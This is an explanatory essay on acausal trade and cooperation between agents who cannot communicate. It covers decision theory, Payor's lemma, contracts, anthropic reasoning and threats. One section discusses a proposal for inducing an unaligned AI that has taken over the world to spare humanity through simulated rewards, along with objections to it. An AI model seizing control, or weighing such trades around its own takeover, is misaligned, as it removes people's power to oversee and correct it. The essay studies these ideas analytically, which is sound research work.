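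Nash equilibrium is of little use here because it treats the players as opaque. In Treutlein's main model, the only Nash equilibria are those in which everyone pursues their own goals. He instead uses Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, a shared set of beliefs about what everyone will do in which each action a player might take is best given what it implies about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies, as does any outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium. Alice and Bob therefore have to guess which of many possible trades the other has in mind. Treutlein thinks the Nash bargaining solution could be a natural choice, but agents with another idea of fairness might pick a different one.

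### Whether anyone needs a simulation

In the usual story, civilization A simulates civilization B, which is simulating A, which is simulating B, and so on. Through these nested simulations they reach an agreement, and each carries out its part at home.

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) thinks such agreements would work through the two sides reasoning about each other rather than through nested simulations. Nested simulations take a lot of computation and may never end, whereas the reasoning can be a short argument that isn't circular. One of his examples is Payor's lemma, a result in logic. Call the statement "if there is a proof that both sides help, then both sides help" the guarantee, and suppose each side helps if it can prove the guarantee.

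1. A proof that both sides help is easy to turn into a proof of the guarantee, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion is true.
2. So if there is a proof that both sides help, each side can prove the guarantee, and by its rule it helps.
3. Step 2 is itself a proof of the guarantee.
4. Each side can therefore prove the guarantee, and both help.

A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* agrees that simulation is mostly a convenient toy model but is unconvinced by the proofs. Searching for proofs is intractable, and nobody knows how to extend these arguments far beyond simple programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

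Critch also thinks it is inefficient to look for one trading partner at a time, and that a civilization would do better to ask which norms nearly everyone would endorse. He suggests respect for boundaries, such as not entering someone's home or planet without consent. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* takes a similar approach to moral questions, asking which answer a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on. The reviewer finds the emphasis on boundaries plausible but far from clear, since most civilizations might share a norm that humans have never heard of and are breaking, such as one against logarithmic spirals.

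Vladimir Nesov describes a way for agents to coordinate without modelling each other in detail. Both sides follow a contract, a small computation that each allows to control some narrow part of its behaviour, much as people do with a law or a social norm. The contract computes what its followers should do in each kind of situation, and gives the same results wherever it runs. Each side must accept this control before seeing the results, since otherwise each would follow only the ones it liked.

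A critic asked how anyone could know that some giant, messy agent would follow the contract rather than laugh at those who did. Nesov replied that the contract only has to reason about a class of agents as a whole, for example whether enough of them would take part. That question is easier, but it still matters, because if few agents give the contract any influence, p − q is small and following it is a waste.

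| Basis for the trade | What each side must know about the other |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Its whole decision procedure, and enough about its surroundings to run it |
| Proof | The exact rule it follows |
| Contract | That enough agents like it follow the same contract |
| Similarity alone | That it reasons similarly enough for (p − q)b to be greater than c |

Critch and Nesov are probably right that simulation is unnecessary. Drescher's slow predictor could predict what the agent would do without being able to simulate it. But the less each side knows about the other, the more the trade depends on guessing how strangers reason.

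### Trade between agents who count only causes

Simulation may still matter for causal agents. If Bob decides what to do by simulating Alice, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation, and the simulation's choice does affect Bob.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies this reasoning to Newcomb's problem. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to be real or the predictor's simulation should take only one box. Doing so puts $1 million in the box if she is the simulation and costs her $1,000 if she is real, so it is better by $499,500 on average.

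The same reasoning works for the trade with Bob. Suppose he tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he simulates Alice and does whatever the simulation does. If it lands heads, he decides at random. Then p is 75 percent and q is 25 percent, so an evidential agent helps if b is more than twice c. A causal agent gains b by helping if she is the simulation and loses c if she is real. Her decision depends on how likely she thinks it is that she is the simulation, which philosophers dispute:

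- Tails produces two Alices and heads only one. If she gives all three equal weight, there is a 1/3 chance that she is the simulation, and she helps if b is more than twice c, just like the evidential agent.
- If she keeps the chance of tails at one half and splits it between the two Alices in that case, there is a 1/4 chance that she is the simulation, and she helps only if b is more than three times c.

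Either way, she has to care about what happens to the real Alice, not just about the simulated world she may be living in.

Cooper and colleagues generalise the first approach to cases where nobody runs a literal simulation, reasoning that an agent should perhaps treat an accurate prediction of herself as a copy. They show that a causal agent who does this can always accept the policy that would have been best to choose in advance, provided that the other side's behaviour varies smoothly with hers. If the other side's behaviour can jump, then in some cases no reasonable belief about who she is makes that policy acceptable to her. A causal agent may also accept worse policies.

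### When the sides are unequal

Finnveden extends the condition to unequal partners. Each agent's influence over the other is p − q from that agent's point of view, and its leverage is the benefit it can give divided by what it loses by giving it. If at least one agent can adjust how much it gives, a deal that benefits both exists when the product of both influences and both leverages is greater than 1.

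For example, suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can only send her money. Her leverage is 5 and his is 1. If each has an influence of 0.5, the product of these four numbers is 1.25, which is greater than 1, so a deal is possible. If Bob sends her $2.33, each expects to gain about 17 cents.

Suppose only Alice can predict the other side. Her choice can depend closely on Bob's, so his influence over her might be 0.9. But Bob can't tell what she will do, so her influence over him might be only 0.1. The product falls to 0.45 and no deal is possible. If her influence were zero, no amount of leverage would help, because Alice would know what Bob was going to do and have no reason to return the favor. Bob needs some idea of how she treats people who help her, though he doesn't need to predict as well as she does. He might get this from having seen her earlier, since an agent too complex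 to predict now may once have been simple enough for others to see it commit to returning help.

A weak agent may also have nothing that a powerful one wants. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a solution for humans who lose control of the world to an AI. In other possible histories, humans keep control and eventually command vast resources. These humans could run many convincing simulations of worlds in which an AI has just taken over. If the AI in a simulation lets people live freely on Earth, the humans running it give the AI ten real planets. An AI that takes over a real world can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations, and it would give up one planet by sparing humanity. If it wants as many planets as possible, it should spare people if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is more than 1 in 11.

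Nate Soares, an AI researcher, objects that humans may be so unlikely to keep control that they could offer almost nothing in a trade. Matolcsi replies that they could run more simulations and offer more planets unless the probability is astronomically low. Soares also doubts that the surviving humans could guess what an unknown AI wants, but they could observe the simulated one and let it use its planets as it likes. His last objection is that they might prefer to use the planets for something else. Matolcsi expects at least some people to make the trade, though he accepts that a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible overall, would think it a bad one. He is less sure what would happen if the AI thought that many kinds of simulators with different aims might be watching, in which case it might ignore them all.

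An agent may also pretend to cooperate. Suppose each agent has materials better suited to the other's goal, so it can make either one unit of what the other wants or half a unit of what it wants itself. If both help, each gets 1, and if neither does, each gets 0.5. An agent that seems likely to help but uses its materials for itself gets 1.5 if the other helps.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that ECL removes the incentive to free-ride, because an agent who keeps its resources has to expect similar agents to keep theirs. This is a good reply for agents who take that dependence into account. It doesn't deter an agent who considers only what its choice causes and can pass as a sincere partner, and such agents make trade less attractive for everyone else. In this example, trade is worthwhile only if p − q is above 0.5. If p − q is 0.8 for a sincere partner and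 zero for a pretender, more than 62.5 percent of partners have to be sincere.

### Weak links, unknown values and threats

Humans and distant aliens may think so differently that neither has much influence over the other. Finnveden addresses this problem for cases with many agents on each side. Suppose a million agents like Alice want paperclips and a million like Bob want staples. Alice's group can make six staples with the resources it needs for one paperclip, while Bob's group needs the same resources for either. An agent who joins the trade raises the chance of joining by 10 percentage points for each member of the other group and by 20 for each other member of its own.

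With only one Alice and one Bob, the product of influence and leverage would be 0.06, far too low for a trade. With a million of each, Alice's own sacrifice hardly matters. If she joins, she expects 200,000 more of her own group to give up a paperclip each and 100,000 more of Bob's group to make paperclips. If each of those makes 2.5 paperclips, she expects a net gain of 50,000. Bob expects 600,000 more staples from her group and 500,000 fewer from his own. Both gain because the trade now depends on how their influence over the other group compares with their influence over their own, not on the size of either. The calculation assumes that everyone knows these figures and knows that the others know them.

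In a simple version of Treutlein's model, the gains from trade fall faster than the share of suitable partners. There are two goals, and the benefit to each grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. If half of all agents have each goal, everyone gives half of their resources to the other goal and gains 41 percent. If agents think that only a quarter of the others have the other goal, they give it 10 percent of their resources and gain about 5 percent. If they think a tenth do, they give about 1 percent and gain 0.6 percent. Stuart Armstrong calls this a "double decrease", because there are fewer partners and each one gives less. The gains shrink more slowly if returns diminish faster.

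Agents also have to guess what their partners value. Forethought suggests funding things that almost everyone values a little. Suppose Alice cares a thousand times as much about a galaxy full of copies of herself as about one full of happy strangers, and a million other agents have similar preferences about their own copies. If she has an influence of 0.01 over each of them, choosing happy strangers for her own galaxy leads her to expect about 10,000 more such galaxies elsewhere. Together, these are worth ten times as much to her as the galaxy of copies she gives up. This works only if the agents share some values, and those values could be bad, such as a desire to punish wrongdoers excessively.

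There may also be too many possible partners to investigate. A critic of Tom Davidson's *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* pointed out that no civilization could simulate all the others, so each might take the benefits of trade without giving anything in return. Davidson replied that if each simulates a million others, each is simulated a million times on average. A civilization could then reward only those it sees rewarding the civilizations they simulate. He thinks this arrangement would be stable but isn't sure civilizations could reach it.

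Even if they did, some might do better by trading among themselves at others' expense. Finnveden imagines two people who each have a button that takes $1 from the person pressing it and $1 from a third person, and gives $3 to the other button holder. If both press, they each gain $2, but the third person loses $2 and would prefer that nobody cooperated. Treutlein shows that if the agents left out of a deal pursue their own goals, there may be no agreement that every group wants to stay in.

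The objection about threats has the weakest replies. An agent who can predict others well enough to reward them can also predict whether they would give in to a threat. Matolcsi says his proposal is an offer, because the simulators would not punish an AI that refused, and he thinks a smart AI might ignore threats anyway. Others could still make threats, though. Forethought expects groups that trade to be better off overall by their own standards even if others threaten them, but warns that agents who care mainly about preventing bad outcomes might not be. Treutlein finds that if bargaining starts from what each side could threaten to do, the result can be worse than if the agents had all ignored each other. He leaves open whether agents who never communicate should expect each other to bargain that way.
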